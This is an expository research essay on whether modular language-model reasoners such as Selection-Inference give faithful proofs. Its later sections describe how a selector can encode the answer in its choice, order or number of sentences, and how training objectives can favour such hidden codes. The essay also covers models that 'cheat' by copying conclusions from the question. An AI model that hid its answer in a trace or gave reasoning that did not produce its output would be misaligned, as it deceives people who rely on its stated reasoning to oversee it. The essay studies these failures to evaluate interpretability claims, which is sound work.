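# Faithfulness by construction: does restricting what each reasoning module sees make the answer depend on the proof?

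## Modular reasoners and the meaning of "faithful"

A modular reasoner is a question-answering system that splits its work among several language models, or several calls to one model, and gives each only part of the problem. One module picks out relevant statements, another draws a conclusion from them, and a last one turns the conclusion into an answer. The steps the system writes out along the way are its trace, which people call a proof when each step should follow logically from stated premises.

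Designers usually split a reasoner into modules so that people can trust its stated reasoning. A single large model that prints some reasoning and then an answer may have reached the answer another way, since nothing in its architecture forces the answer to depend on the printed reasoning. Designers of modular reasoners try to force this dependence by withholding inputs from some modules, which is called restricted information flow. They argue that if the answering module never receives the original problem, it has to work from the proof, and they call this faithfulness by construction. But "faithful" can refer to several different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

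### Rule-based deduction

The easiest place to see the difference is a kind of puzzle that supplies a few facts and a few if-then rules in plain English, then poses a statement to judge. Here is a small one:

1. Erin is quiet.
2. Erin is young.
3. Quiet people are kind.
4. Kind people are green.
5. Rough people are cold.

Question: is Erin green?

The answer is true, and the proof takes two steps. Sentences (1) and (3) imply that Erin is kind, which together with (4) implies that Erin is green. Sentences (2) and (5) are distractors.

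Now ask whether Erin is cold. No chain of rules gets there, because nothing makes Erin rough, and the right response depends on a convention. Under a closed-world assumption, whatever has no proof is false. Under an open-world assumption the answer is "unknown", and "false" applies only when the rules prove the opposite. ("Erin is not green" is false either way.)

Puzzles like this go back to *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). A program generated small random theories of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derived everything that follows from them, and put the result into English with templates. One of the paper's examples has the same structure as Erin's puzzle: Bob is big, therefore rough, therefore green. The rules link properties such as "kind" and "green" arbitrarily, so general knowledge is of little use. True and false answers were equally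 common, so guessing scored 50%. The models answered only true or false, without a proof.

A later system called PRover was the first to produce proofs along with the answers. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) got more of the proofs right and released new versions of the puzzles, and its name now refers to both the model and the data. The data come in five sets of about 100,000 questions each, with proofs of up to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, in closed-world and open-world versions. Erin's question has depth two. Since a program generated every puzzle, a program can also check every proof. The data list all the valid proofs of each provable answer, and some of the deeper questions have more than 3,000 proofs.

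The second relevant dataset, EntailmentBank, is looser and closer to ordinary reasoning. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had trained annotators write proofs for 1,840 grade-school science questions, which took about twenty minutes each. The average proof has 3.2 steps. One problem built on this material asks how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The premises state that runways are pathways for airplanes, that airports have runways, and that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways increases, so the answer is to build more runways. That answer doesn't strictly follow from the premises, but the annotators' standard was whether "a person would typically infer" each conclusion.

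The original EntailmentBank task merges the question and its correct answer into one statement and asks the model to build a proof of it, so the model only has to support a known answer. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, reworked the data so that the model receives a question, answer choices and a list of sentences, and must find the answer itself. Task 1 supplies only the sentences that the proof needs, and Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors. Even so, a model that learned school science in training can often answer without a proof, which is hardly possible with the Erin puzzle.

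### Erin's question in three modules

The main example of the modular design extends *Selection-Inference* (2022), by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, which already hid the question from the module that writes conclusions. Given Erin's puzzle, Creswell and Shanahan's system would run as follows.

The selector receives the question and all five sentences. It may reply only with sentence numbers in a fixed pattern, such as "3. We know that 1.", which keeps it from making up facts. Ordinary code then replaces the numbers with the sentences, giving "Quiet people are kind. We know that Erin is quiet." The inference module receives only that text, without the question about green, and continues with "Therefore, Erin is kind." This conclusion joins the list as sentence (6).

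Next comes the halter, the module that decides when to stop. It receives the latest conclusion, "Erin is kind", together with the question, and returns "unknown", which sends the system into a second round:

| Module | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | The question and sentences (1) to (6) | "4. We know that 6." |
| Inference module | "Kind people are green. We know that Erin is kind." | "Therefore, Erin is green." |
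| Halter | "Erin is green" and the question | True |

If the halter still returns "unknown" after a preset number of rounds, "unknown" becomes the final answer. Creswell and Shanahan used only open-world problems that have proofs, so "unknown" is never correct in their ProofWriter data.

The last module, the halter, reads only the latest line of the proof, and for ProofWriter problems it also reads the question. The design is often described as showing the last module only the proof, which is not quite right. For the science problems, Creswell and Shanahan split the halter's job into two calls. The first takes the question and the latest conclusion and decides whether to stop. The second takes the conclusion and the answer choices, without the question, and picks the closest match. The halter does not receive the original list of sentences in any version.

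### Three things a proof can be

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the standard vocabulary in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a system in which the main model makes a decision and a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by humans, then composes a reason for it. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning a trace that supports an answer reached in some other way.

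One version of ProofWriter prints the answer before the proof. Because it writes from left to right, the printed proof cannot have influenced the answer, whatever the network computed internally. When Tafjord and colleagues trained this version on questions of up to three steps and tested it on open-world questions of five, it got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs, which had to match a reference proof exactly. A second version derives one new fact at a time, adds it to the list, and looks for the question among the results once it can derive no more facts. On the same test, it got 98.8% of the answers and 86.4% of the proofs right. Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs faithful "by definition", because the model really took each step. That seems right about the order of the steps, but it is less clear that the proof reflects how the model derived each fact. Within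 a step, the model still has access to the whole list, and it prints the new fact before the sentences that supposedly support it. Separating the selector from the inference module avoids that particular problem.

For systems of this kind, causal faithfulness is a more useful notion than Jacovi and Goldberg's broader one. A trace is causally faithful if the system produced the answer through it, so that changing the trace's content would change the answer accordingly. Creswell and Shanahan instead say that a system reasons faithfully when its computations mirror the textbook definition of a valid argument. This definition covers the quality of the argument as well as its role in producing the answer.

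The usual term for the quality of the argument is justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not explain how anyone made it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) makes the same distinction between good reasons and actual reasons, and criticizes research on explaining AI systems for often presenting the first as the second. A valid proof that Erin is green shows why the answer is true, given the premises, even if the system chose that answer by flipping a coin.

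Philosophers know this problem from the study of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* is about the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, as opposed to good reasons the person merely has. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, illustrates the difference with two jurors who have the same strong evidence of guilt from the same trial. One convicts because of that evidence, and the other convicts because the defendant looks suspicious.

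Turri also argues that being moved by good reasons isn't enough either. In his example, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these premises that the Spurs will win. One reasons properly, but the other follows a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises, so his belief is badly founded even though it depends on the right facts. An inference module could make the same mistake, so someone has to check the steps even when the answer was clearly derived through them.

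Erin's puzzle can show each property in isolation. If the trace is "Rough people are cold. Erin is young. Therefore, Erin is green", a halter that reads only the last line answers true. If the last line is instead "Erin is not green", it answers false. The trace is causally faithful because the answer depends on it, but its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

As an example of justification alone, suppose a system answers "true" by default and then prints `# rule4%conc1 # rule3%conc2 fact1`. This is the correct two-step proof in ProofWriter's notation, where "conc1" stands for "Erin is green" and "conc2" for "Erin is kind". The proof justifies the answer but had no part in producing it, and it is unreadable to anyone who hasn't learned the notation.

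An explanation that is only plausible is the kind to worry about. The same habitual guesser might print: "Erin is young. Young people are kind. Kind people are green. So Erin is green." This reads as smoothly as the real proof, and readers have to check the list to notice that it has no rule about young people.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They reject asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to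 do better with it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

A reader can check whether a proof is valid using only the proof and the premises, but finding out whether the proof produced the answer requires an intervention, in which someone alters the proof to see whether the answer changes.

### Arrows and bits

A causal diagram makes the designers' claim precise. It has an arrow from one item to another whenever the system uses the first as an input to compute the second. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the diagram for an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. The mediated path runs from the prompt to the reasoning text and then to the answer. The direct path is a single arrow from the prompt to the answer.

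Restricting information flow amounts to deleting the direct path from the question to the answer. In Creswell and Shanahan's diagram, their system is the only one compared that has no arrow between the two, although their ProofWriter halter receives the question, which restores the direct path. The question must still affect the answer along the mediated path, because a selector without the question, which is about green, would have no basis for selecting sentence (4).

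A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. Answering Erin's question takes one bit if true and false are equally likely. Picking one sentence out of five can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits.

Jia and colleagues use this way of counting to split faithfulness into three requirements. A trace is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains after reading it. It is complete if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the trace is known. It is necessary if altering the trace alters the answer. A trace written after the fact can easily meet the first two requirements. "Therefore, Erin is green" leaves zero bits of uncertainty about the answer, even if the system reached that answer before writing the trace.

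Even the third requirement is incomplete, because one thing can cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in which a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about the leg, but it is no evidence for it. Similarly, a halter that answered "true" whenever a proof had exactly two steps would depend on the proof, since lengthening the proof would change the answer, but it would not depend on what the proof's sentences say.

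Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a system is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it, and they expect tests to show degrees of faithfulness that vary with the task and even the input. Faithfulness by construction is one such claim, though the argument for it is unusually concrete. If the last module can't see the problem directly, any information it gets about the problem must come through the proof. But must its answer then depend on the proof's content?

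## What the restriction proves

Withholding inputs from a module rules out some ways of reaching the answer, and which ones it rules out depends on what each module receives. Creswell and Shanahan's system is a good one to check because their paper includes the prompts, samples of the training data and more than forty finished proofs.

### Four modules, trained separately

The full system consists of the selector, the inference module, the halter and a value function, which scores unfinished proofs. Each is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Creswell and Shanahan trained each one on its own task, using steps taken from the reference proofs, and never trained the system as a whole to get answers right.

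Each step of a reference proof supplies one training example for the selector. The input is the numbered sentences, any earlier conclusions and the question. The target is a string such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1." In the printed examples, the target then states the conclusion. When the system runs, ordinary code keeps the sentence numbers and discards the rest, so the inference module never receives the selector's version of the conclusion. But the selector was still trained to predict what follows from the sentences it selects, with the question as part of its input.

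Selecting sentences by number stops the selector from making up facts, which Creswell and colleagues found it often did in the earlier system, when it could write out its selection freely. They found the same problem in ordinary chain of thought, where a single model writes its reasoning and then its answer in one continuous text. Asked for the color of Julius, who is a frog, one such model wrote that Brian is a frog and that Brian is green, so Julius must be green. In the premises, Brian is a rhino. A selector that can only output numbers cannot add "Brian is a frog", though it can still pick sentences that don't belong together.

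The inference module trains on the same steps, with the selected sentences as input and the conclusion as the target. In the earlier system, it passed 99% accuracy on ProofWriter after 300 training steps, whereas Creswell and colleagues trained the selector for 40,000. They explain that choosing the first sentences of a long proof is hard because it takes planning. So most of the problem-solving seems to happen in the selector, which sees the question, and little in the inference module, which does not.

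For a science question, the halter's first prompt is `Question: {question} Given {inference}. Do you know the answer?` The training target is "No" for every intermediate conclusion of a reference proof and "Yes" for the last one. If the halter answers "Yes", it gets a second prompt, `Given {inference}. Which of the following most closely matches: {choices}?`, with the correct choice as the training target. The same network handles both prompts in separate calls, so the only thing carried over from the first call is that the reply was "Yes". ProofWriter problems use a single prompt, `Given {inference}. {question}`, with a training target of "Unknown" for intermediate conclusions and "True" or "False" for the last.

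The value function receives the sentences, the question and the whole proof so far, which is more than any other module receives. Its prompt ends with "The above reasoning steps are", and the model completes it with "correct" or "incorrect". To make incorrect examples, Creswell and Shanahan swapped one selected sentence for a random one and had the inference module draw a conclusion from the altered selection. At run time, the system generates several candidate steps, scores them, and continues only the best few proofs, a procedure called beam search.

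### Steps, traces and validity

Creswell and Shanahan build up their notion of a valid proof in four definitions:

1. A *step* is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩. The selection *s* is a set of statements, and the inference *i* is a single statement.
2. A *trace* is a pair ⟨*C*, *𝒯*⟩, where the context *C* is the set of supplied statements and *𝒯* is a sequence of steps.
3. A trace is *connected* if every selected statement is either in *C* or the inference of an earlier step.
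4. A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every step is correct, meaning that *i* logically follows from *s*.

In Erin's proof, the first selection contains "Quiet people are kind" and "Erin is quiet", both from the context. The second contains "Kind people are green", also from the context, and "Erin is kind", which is the first inference. The trace is therefore connected, and since both inferences follow, it is valid.

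The design guarantees connectedness, because the selector can only pick, by number, from a list of supplied sentences and earlier conclusions. Creswell and Shanahan still found made-up facts in 1% of the science problems without distractors. They think the selector probably broke the required format in those cases, and point out that a filter could remove such outputs.

A connected trace can still contain invalid inferences. "Rough people are cold. We know that Erin is young. Therefore, Erin is green" is connected. So is a proof whose second step relies on a false conclusion from the first, because a conclusion joins the list as soon as the inference module writes it.

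The design doesn't guarantee that each step is correct. If every step were correct, the first inference would follow from sentences in *C*, and each later one would follow from sentences in *C* and earlier inferences. Every inference would then follow from *C*, so the final conclusion would be true whenever the sentences in *C* are. But one incorrect step undermines every later step that relies on it.

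Creswell and Shanahan tested how safe it is to assume correct steps by giving the inference module correct selections. On ProofWriter, it wrote exactly the expected conclusion every time for problems of one, two and three steps, and 99.9% of the time for five steps. On the science problems, 64% of its conclusions matched the annotators' by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, although a conclusion can differ from theirs and still be reasonable.

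The guarantee also requires the module to behave well when the selection is bad, but its training doesn't cover that case. Every training example pairs a selection with a conclusion that follows from it, so none has the target "nothing follows". On ProofWriter's templated sentences, a module could get a perfect score on good selections by copying whatever comes after "then" in the rule and filling in the right name, without checking whether the facts meet the rule's conditions.

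Some of the printed steps look like the work of such a module. In one from the earlier system, the selected rule is "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white", and the selected facts are that Erin is green and rough. The module concludes that Erin is white, which is true, but only because of a different rule that the selector didn't pick. One of Creswell and Shanahan's deliberately incorrect training examples contains a similar mistake. The random replacement is a rule about people who are nice and not cold, and the module applies it to a bald eagle, though none of the selected sentences indicates that the eagle isn't cold.

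The value function should filter out such steps, but it was trained to score more than validity. Its training data counted a step as correct only if it was logically valid and belonged to the shortest reference proof, so a valid step outside that proof counted as incorrect. The printed ProofWriter examples suggest that the scores conflate the two criteria. At least two of the ten highest-scoring proofs contain an invalid step. One applies a rule about anything that is green and needs the mouse, on the grounds that the *dog* is green and the *bald eagle* needs the mouse. Four of the five lowest-scoring proofs match the reference proof word for word. All fifteen proofs end in the right answer, so neither a high score nor a right answer is good evidence that a proof is valid.

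The four definitions also don't mention the question or the answer. A valid trace can be irrelevant to the question, and the halter can choose the wrong answer even when the trace is relevant. In one science problem, the trace ended with the correct conclusion that wave energy and tidal energy are both renewable, but the halter answered "Wave energy is renewable" instead of choosing the option that both are. Even with reference proofs instead of generated ones, the science halter got only 88.8% of the answers right.

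### How a trace screens off the question

A valid proof justifies the answer but did not necessarily cause it. The argument that the proof caused the answer comes from the dependency diagram.

In a graph of the design, the nodes are the question *Q*, the context *C*, the trace *T* and the answer *A*. Arrows run from *Q* and *C* to *T* because the selector reads both. Another arrow runs from *T* to *A*, and in the ideal version of the design it is the only arrow into *A*.

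The answer is then some function of the trace, plus whatever randomness comes from sampling the model's output: *A* = *f*(*T*, *U*), where *U* is noise unrelated to the problem. Now hold the trace fixed at one particular text. The probability of each answer depends only on that text and the noise, whatever the question and context happened to be:

P(*A* | *T*, *Q*, *C*) = P(*A* | *T*)

Statisticians say that *T* *screens off* *Q* and *C* from *A*, meaning that someone who already knows the trace can't predict the answer any better by learning the question. An intervention that swaps the question but keeps the trace also can't change the answer, apart from random variation.

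The earlier system comes very close to this ideal on a set of puzzles called bAbI. One of them asks what Emily is afraid of. The selector passes on "emily is a cat" and "cats are afraid of wolves", the inference module writes "emily is afraid of wolves", and code takes the last word, "wolves", as the answer. Nothing after the selector receives the question, and the number of steps is fixed in advance, so the question can't affect when the reasoning stops. Creswell and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer", which is true for these puzzles.

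This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the modules are trained. It excludes the simplest kind of post-hoc explanation, in which the answering module solves the problem itself and ignores the trace. But it doesn't establish that the answer depends on the trace. A halter that always returned "true" would satisfy the equation, because its answer wouldn't depend on any input.

The equation establishes actual dependence only if the system is also accurate. Suppose that true and false are equally common and that the system is right 90% of the time. Its answers then carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer. The last module can't create information about a problem it never receives, so the trace must carry at least that much too (by the data-processing inequality). A screened-off module that beats chance must therefore be using information from the trace. That information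 could come from the meaning of the sentences or from something incidental, such as the number of steps.

The same reasoning applies within each step, where the question can affect the inference only through the selection. Creswell and Shanahan's implementation matches the diagram here, because the inference module receives only the selected text.

Beam search weakens this a little. The inference module samples its conclusions, so the same selection can lead to different ones, and the value function, which takes the question as input, helps determine which survive. The conclusion of a surviving step can therefore depend on the question even when the selection is the same. This hardly matters for ProofWriter, where the module almost always writes the same conclusion for a given selection, but it could matter more for science problems.

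### The halter that reads the question

The bigger exception is the ProofWriter halter, whose prompt includes the question despite the claim in Creswell and Shanahan's diagram.

Two of their printed examples show the effect. Both have the same context, which includes the fact that the cat eats the bald eagle and a rule that the bald eagle is not kind if someone eats it. Both also have the same one-step proof, which ends with "the bald eagle is not kind". The system answers True when asked whether "The bald eagle is not kind" is true, and False when asked whether "The bald eagle is kind" is true. The answer therefore depends on the question as well as the proof.

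Both answers are right, and the halter needed the question to give them, because "true" has no meaning until someone specifies which statement it applies to. Without the question, the halter would have to give the same answer in both cases and would get one wrong.

Creswell and Shanahan defend the prompt in a footnote. They write that the data includes both every statement and its negation, so a halter that used only the question would score 50%. This fits Tafjord and colleagues' account of the data, in which questions can be positive or negated and the answers are evenly divided.

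The footnote establishes that the question is uninformative on its own, but it could still be informative when combined with something else. For the bald eagle pair, the proof alone also gives 50%, because the same proof goes with True once and with False once. By the footnote's reasoning, the answer wouldn't depend on the proof either. The question and the conclusion each supply zero bits alone, but together they supply one bit, which is the whole answer.

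This combination is harmless when the proof is complete, because the halter only has to compare two statements and check whether one contains a "not". The risk comes from a conclusion too weak to settle the question. Suppose a proof stops at "Erin is kind", and 80% of the kind people in the training puzzles are green. A halter could answer true to "Erin is green" and false to "Erin is not green" and be right 80% of the time, even though the step from kind to green is missing from the proof. A halter given only the question would still be right 50% of the time, so the footnote's argument would not cover this case.

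Two other features of the setup offer better protection. ProofWriter's rules link properties arbitrarily, so across many puzzles, kind people shouldn't be green more often than chance. The halter is also trained to answer "Unknown" when given an intermediate conclusion, which discourages it from answering early. Both features come from the data and the training, not from restricting what each module sees, and they might not hold for another dataset.

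They would be much less reassuring for science questions, where a model's general knowledge can often fill in a missing step. For those problems, Creswell and Shanahan did keep the question out of the answering prompt. The halter still receives the answer choices, which they say couldn't answer the question by themselves. Some indirect support comes from Creswell and colleagues, who gave language models only the answer options from a range of multiple-choice tasks and found average accuracy within 0.08% of chance. But those models had no special training on the tasks, whereas the halter was trained on choices paired with correct answers.

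The halter can also answer correctly when the conclusion only narrows the choices. One question asks what type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, and the choices are moist and warm, moist and cool, dry and warm, and dry and cool. The system's final conclusion is that the air mass formed close to the ocean "would be warm", which rules out only the two cool choices. The halter correctly answers "moist and warm". One of the premises describes the air as humid, but the halter never receives the premises. It may have guessed, or it may have used what the network learned in training about air near oceans, which restricting its inputs doesn't remove.

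For true-or-false questions, a program could make the final comparison instead, as in the step-by-step version of ProofWriter. Its model never receives the question. Simple code negates the question by adding or removing "not", and the program searches the model's conclusions for both versions. The question still affects the answer directly, but only through a lookup that anyone can inspect. The earlier Selection-Inference system used a cruder lookup, which labeled a statement true if a conclusion matched it and false otherwise. Under that rule, a proof that doesn't reach the statement produces the answer "false", which is right half the time on balanced data.

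### Comparison with a single model

EntailmentWriter, the model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on EntailmentBank, has none of these divisions. It receives the sentences, the question, the correct answer and the merged statement that it has to prove. *RLET* (2022), which presents a later system for the same task, describes it as generating the whole tree in a single pass. A finished proof looks like this:

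`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

Here "int1" is an intermediate conclusion and "hypot" is the statement to be proved. EntailmentWriter also refers to sentences by label, which largely stops it from making up premises. But it writes every intermediate conclusion with the statement to be proved in its input, and the last step just asserts that this statement follows. *METGEN* (2022) proposes a modular alternative and objects that how the model gets from its inputs to the tree remains "implicit and invisible".

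Creswell and Shanahan adapted EntailmentWriter to ProofWriter problems by having it print an answer after its last conclusion. They found that it often "cheats", writing a final conclusion that helps answer the question but doesn't follow from the selected statements. When asked whether "The dog does not chase the dog" is true, the model selected the rule that nice things chase the cow and the statement that the dog chases the cow, then concluded that the dog does not chase the dog. Neither selected sentence is about anything chasing the dog, so the conclusion probably came from the question. A separate inference module can still make logical mistakes, as the earlier examples show, but it can't copy its conclusion from the question because it never receives the question.

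In chain of thought, too, a single model receives everything, and Creswell and colleagues place it in a gray area between post-hoc explanation and causal reasoning. The table lists what is available at each point in the three systems:

| System and module | Question | Supplied sentences | Trace so far | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Reasoning: selector | Yes | All | Earlier conclusions | Sentence numbers |
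| Faithful Reasoning: inference module | No | Selected ones only | Selected conclusions only | One conclusion |
| Faithful Reasoning: ProofWriter halter | Yes | None | Latest conclusion | True, False or Unknown |
| Faithful Reasoning: science halter, stopping prompt | Yes, with choices | None | Latest conclusion | Yes or No |
| Faithful Reasoning: science halter, answering prompt | Choices only | None | Latest conclusion | One of the choices |
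| Faithful Reasoning: value function | Yes | All | All steps | A score for the latest step |
| EntailmentWriter | Yes, with the correct answer | All | Everything written so far | The whole proof |
| Chain of thought | Yes | All | Everything written so far | Reasoning, then an answer |

In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the question still shapes the trace by guiding the selector, affecting which candidate steps the value function keeps, and helping determine when the halter stops. If the question were instead whether Erin is kind, the same five sentences should produce a proof of one step instead of two. The screening-off equation allows all of this because it only concerns what happens after the trace is complete. It would still hold if the selector had computed an answer first and then passed on genuine sentences that lead to it, or had encoded the answer in how it arranged them.

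The printed proofs contain a small example of what such a signal could look like. Two ProofWriter problems have opposite questions about whether the bald eagle sees the rabbit, and their proofs differ only in how often they repeat the first step. That step appears three times when the answer is False and twice when it is True. The premises were in a different order in the two problems, so the difference is probably an accident. But a module trained on enough proofs with that pattern could learn to count the repetitions and ignore the content of the steps.

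## How selection and stopping can still carry the answer

Hiding the question from later modules doesn't stop an earlier module from deciding the answer and passing it on. Critics first made this argument about rationale models, which have two modules. A selector reads a whole text, such as a film review, and picks a few words, called the rationale. A predictor receives only those words and labels the review positive or negative. Since the predictor has no other input, designers often treat the rationale as the explanation of its answer. Creswell and colleagues call their system's reasoning "causal" for much the same reason.

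### A classifier hidden in the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a rationale model that restricts information exactly as intended and still explains nothing. It takes three steps to build:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to judge whole reviews.
2. Write a selector that runs this classifier, then passes on the first word of the review if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
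3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's verdicts from the selected words alone.

Suppose a review begins "The film drags" and the classifier judges it negative. The selector passes "The film" to the predictor, which has learned to count words and answers "negative". For a positive review with the same opening, the predictor would receive only "The". The finished model should be as accurate as the hidden classifier. It also satisfies the screening-off equation, because the original review can't affect the answer once the rationale is fixed. Deleting "film" would flip the answer, so the rationale passes a simple causal test. But "The film" doesn't explain why the review was negative.

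This is answer encoding, in which the selector conveys the answer through its choice of items, or through their order or number. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an earlier example, in which the selector passes on the first word of a text for one answer and the last word for the other. In the version in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the selector passes on a single comma or a single period.

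Anyone who looked at a few of these rationales would notice something wrong, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. The hidden classifier still decides the verdict, but the selector now uses a list of typical positive and negative words to choose the rationale. It passes on the three most positive words in the review after a positive verdict, or the three most negative after a negative one. The rationale might be "tedious, dull, weak", which looks like a sensible basis for a negative verdict even if the classifier reacted to the director's name.

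The last step is to train a single network to imitate the classifier and the selector together, a technique called distillation. The resulting network looks like any other selector, with no separate classifier to find. Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible enough selector could learn the same behavior in ordinary training. Their construction shows that a selector can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

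Designers have tried to rule out such codes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* requires the unselected words to be much less informative than the selected ones:

H(*Y* | *R*ᶜ) ≥ H(*Y* | *R*) + *h*

Here *Y* is the answer, *R* is the rationale, *R*ᶜ is the rest of the text, H measures the remaining uncertainty, and *h* is a fixed margin. The first-word code fails this test because it leaves nearly all the useful words out of the rationale. To enforce the requirement, a third module tries to predict the answer from the rest of the text during training, and the selector loses reward when the prediction is correct.

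Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can get around this by passing on all the informative words along with the one-word or two-word cue, and the predictor can still use only the cue. The extra words would make the rationale look more reasonable without changing how the model reaches its answer.

Requiring that the leftover sentences not be enough to reach the answer would also work poorly for proofs. Some ProofWriter questions have thousands of valid proofs, so the leftover sentences may still prove the answer even when the selector has passed along a valid proof.

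Chang and colleagues propose a different defense, adding a competing selector that takes reviews with the opposite label and is trained to make its rationales look like the genuine ones. The competitor can easily copy a comma code, because commas appear in both kinds of review, but "tedious" is harder to find in a glowing review. This should push selectors toward words that differ between the classes. It doesn't establish that those words were the reason for the verdict, and the disguised version already uses such words.

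### Why joint training can favor a code

The constructions so far rely on someone building the code, or on a selector happening to learn it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the usual training objective can actually favor one. Their results concern joint training, in which the selector and predictor learn together to get final answers right. A common version of the objective rewards accuracy and charges for each selected item:

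score = log P(correct answer | selected items) − *λ* × (number of selected items)

The first term is at most zero, and it equals zero when the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 1. The constant *λ* is the penalty for each item. The proofs also hold for other penalties that rise with the number of items.

Their first lemma covers inputs that fully determine the answer and have at least as many items as there are possible answers. For these inputs, the best-scoring pair of modules selects at most one item per problem. The selector can work out the answer itself and pass on item 1 for the first answer, item 2 for the second, and so on. The predictor can then get the answer from the item's number without using its content.

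Erin's puzzle has five sentences and two possible answers under the closed-world assumption. A simplified system could select all its sentences at once and train on puzzles of this kind. Proving that Erin is green takes three sentences, so selecting the proof scores −3*λ* even with a perfect predictor. If the modules instead learn a code in which sentence (1) means "true" and sentence (2) means "false", the answer is just as accurate and the score is −*λ*. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but here it gives the code a higher score than the proof.

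Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to problems where the answer is uncertain. Each combination of selected items can then stand for a different set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "true", so the code can convey the selector's confidence.

The second lemma concerns items that matter only because they determine which other items matter. The paper's example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means doctors should look at images of the heart. A normal level suggests the pain has another cause, so a chest X-ray may be more useful.

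A jointly trained selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate image and pass on only that image. The predictor can then identify the case from the type of image. Selecting the troponin level as well would incur the penalty *λ* without improving the prediction. By the lemma, when the answer comes from a decision tree with a different set of items at the end of each branch, the best-scoring solution omits the items that only determine the branch.

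Unlike in the comma code, the predictor here uses the selected item's content, but the reader never learns why that item was the relevant one. For example, a system that reasons about benefits could have separate income limits for residents and visitors. It might pass on the residents' limit and Erin's income but leave out the fact that Erin is a resident, so the proof would be missing a premise even though the conclusion was right.

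Both lemmas describe the best possible score, which real training may not reach. They also don't apply directly to Creswell and Shanahan's system, whose modules were trained separately.

But separate training isn't enough by itself. In the construction by Zheng and colleagues, the selector is complete before the predictor starts learning, yet the predictor still learns the code because it trains on that selector's output paired with answers. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes the same problem in models trained afterward to evaluate explanations. If such a model trains on the explanations themselves, it can learn to infer the answer from the positions of the missing items. Training it on randomly chosen selections avoids this, because a random selection carries no code.

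A code could also come from the reference proofs, if false statements happened to have longer ones. A selector that imitated those proofs would reproduce the difference in length, and a last module that saw the whole proof could learn to predict the answer from the proof's length, even though the two modules had never trained together.

### How much room a code has

A true-or-false answer takes one bit, and a choice among four answers takes two. The table gives the number of bits that some typical choices inside a reasoner could carry:

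| Choice | Number of options | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick 2 of 20 statements, ignoring order | 190 | 7.6 bits |
| Pick 2 of 20 statements, in order | 380 | 8.6 bits |
| Stop at one of 8 points | 8 | 3 bits |
| Keep 1 of 20 candidate steps | 20 | 4.3 bits |

An EntailmentBank problem with distractors has roughly 20 statements. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two of 20 statements, dividing by two because each pair comes up twice. If order counts, there are 380.

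These are upper limits, which assume that every option is equally available and that the receiving module can tell all the options apart. A system with 190 possible selections might convey nothing through the choice beyond the content of the statements. For example, Creswell and Shanahan's halter reads only the last line of the proof, so it can't distinguish between pairs that lead to the same conclusion. But two distinguishable conclusions are enough to convey "true" or "false".

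Requiring every step to be valid leaves much less room to encode the answer in the choice of sentences. The five sentences in Erin's example can form ten pairs, but only one pair, "Erin is quiet" and "Quiet people are kind", has a fact that satisfies a rule, so the first selection cannot encode the answer.

After the system has concluded that Erin is kind, it can either apply "Kind people are green" or repeat the first step. Both steps are valid, but the choice between them can carry one bit, which is enough for a repetition code like the one the bald eagle proofs suggested. Banning repeated steps would remove this code. In larger puzzles, though, the system could often derive several unrelated facts, and it could encode the same information in their order.

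Designers also can't solve the problem by limiting how much information the channel can carry, because any channel with enough capacity for the correct answer can also carry a code.

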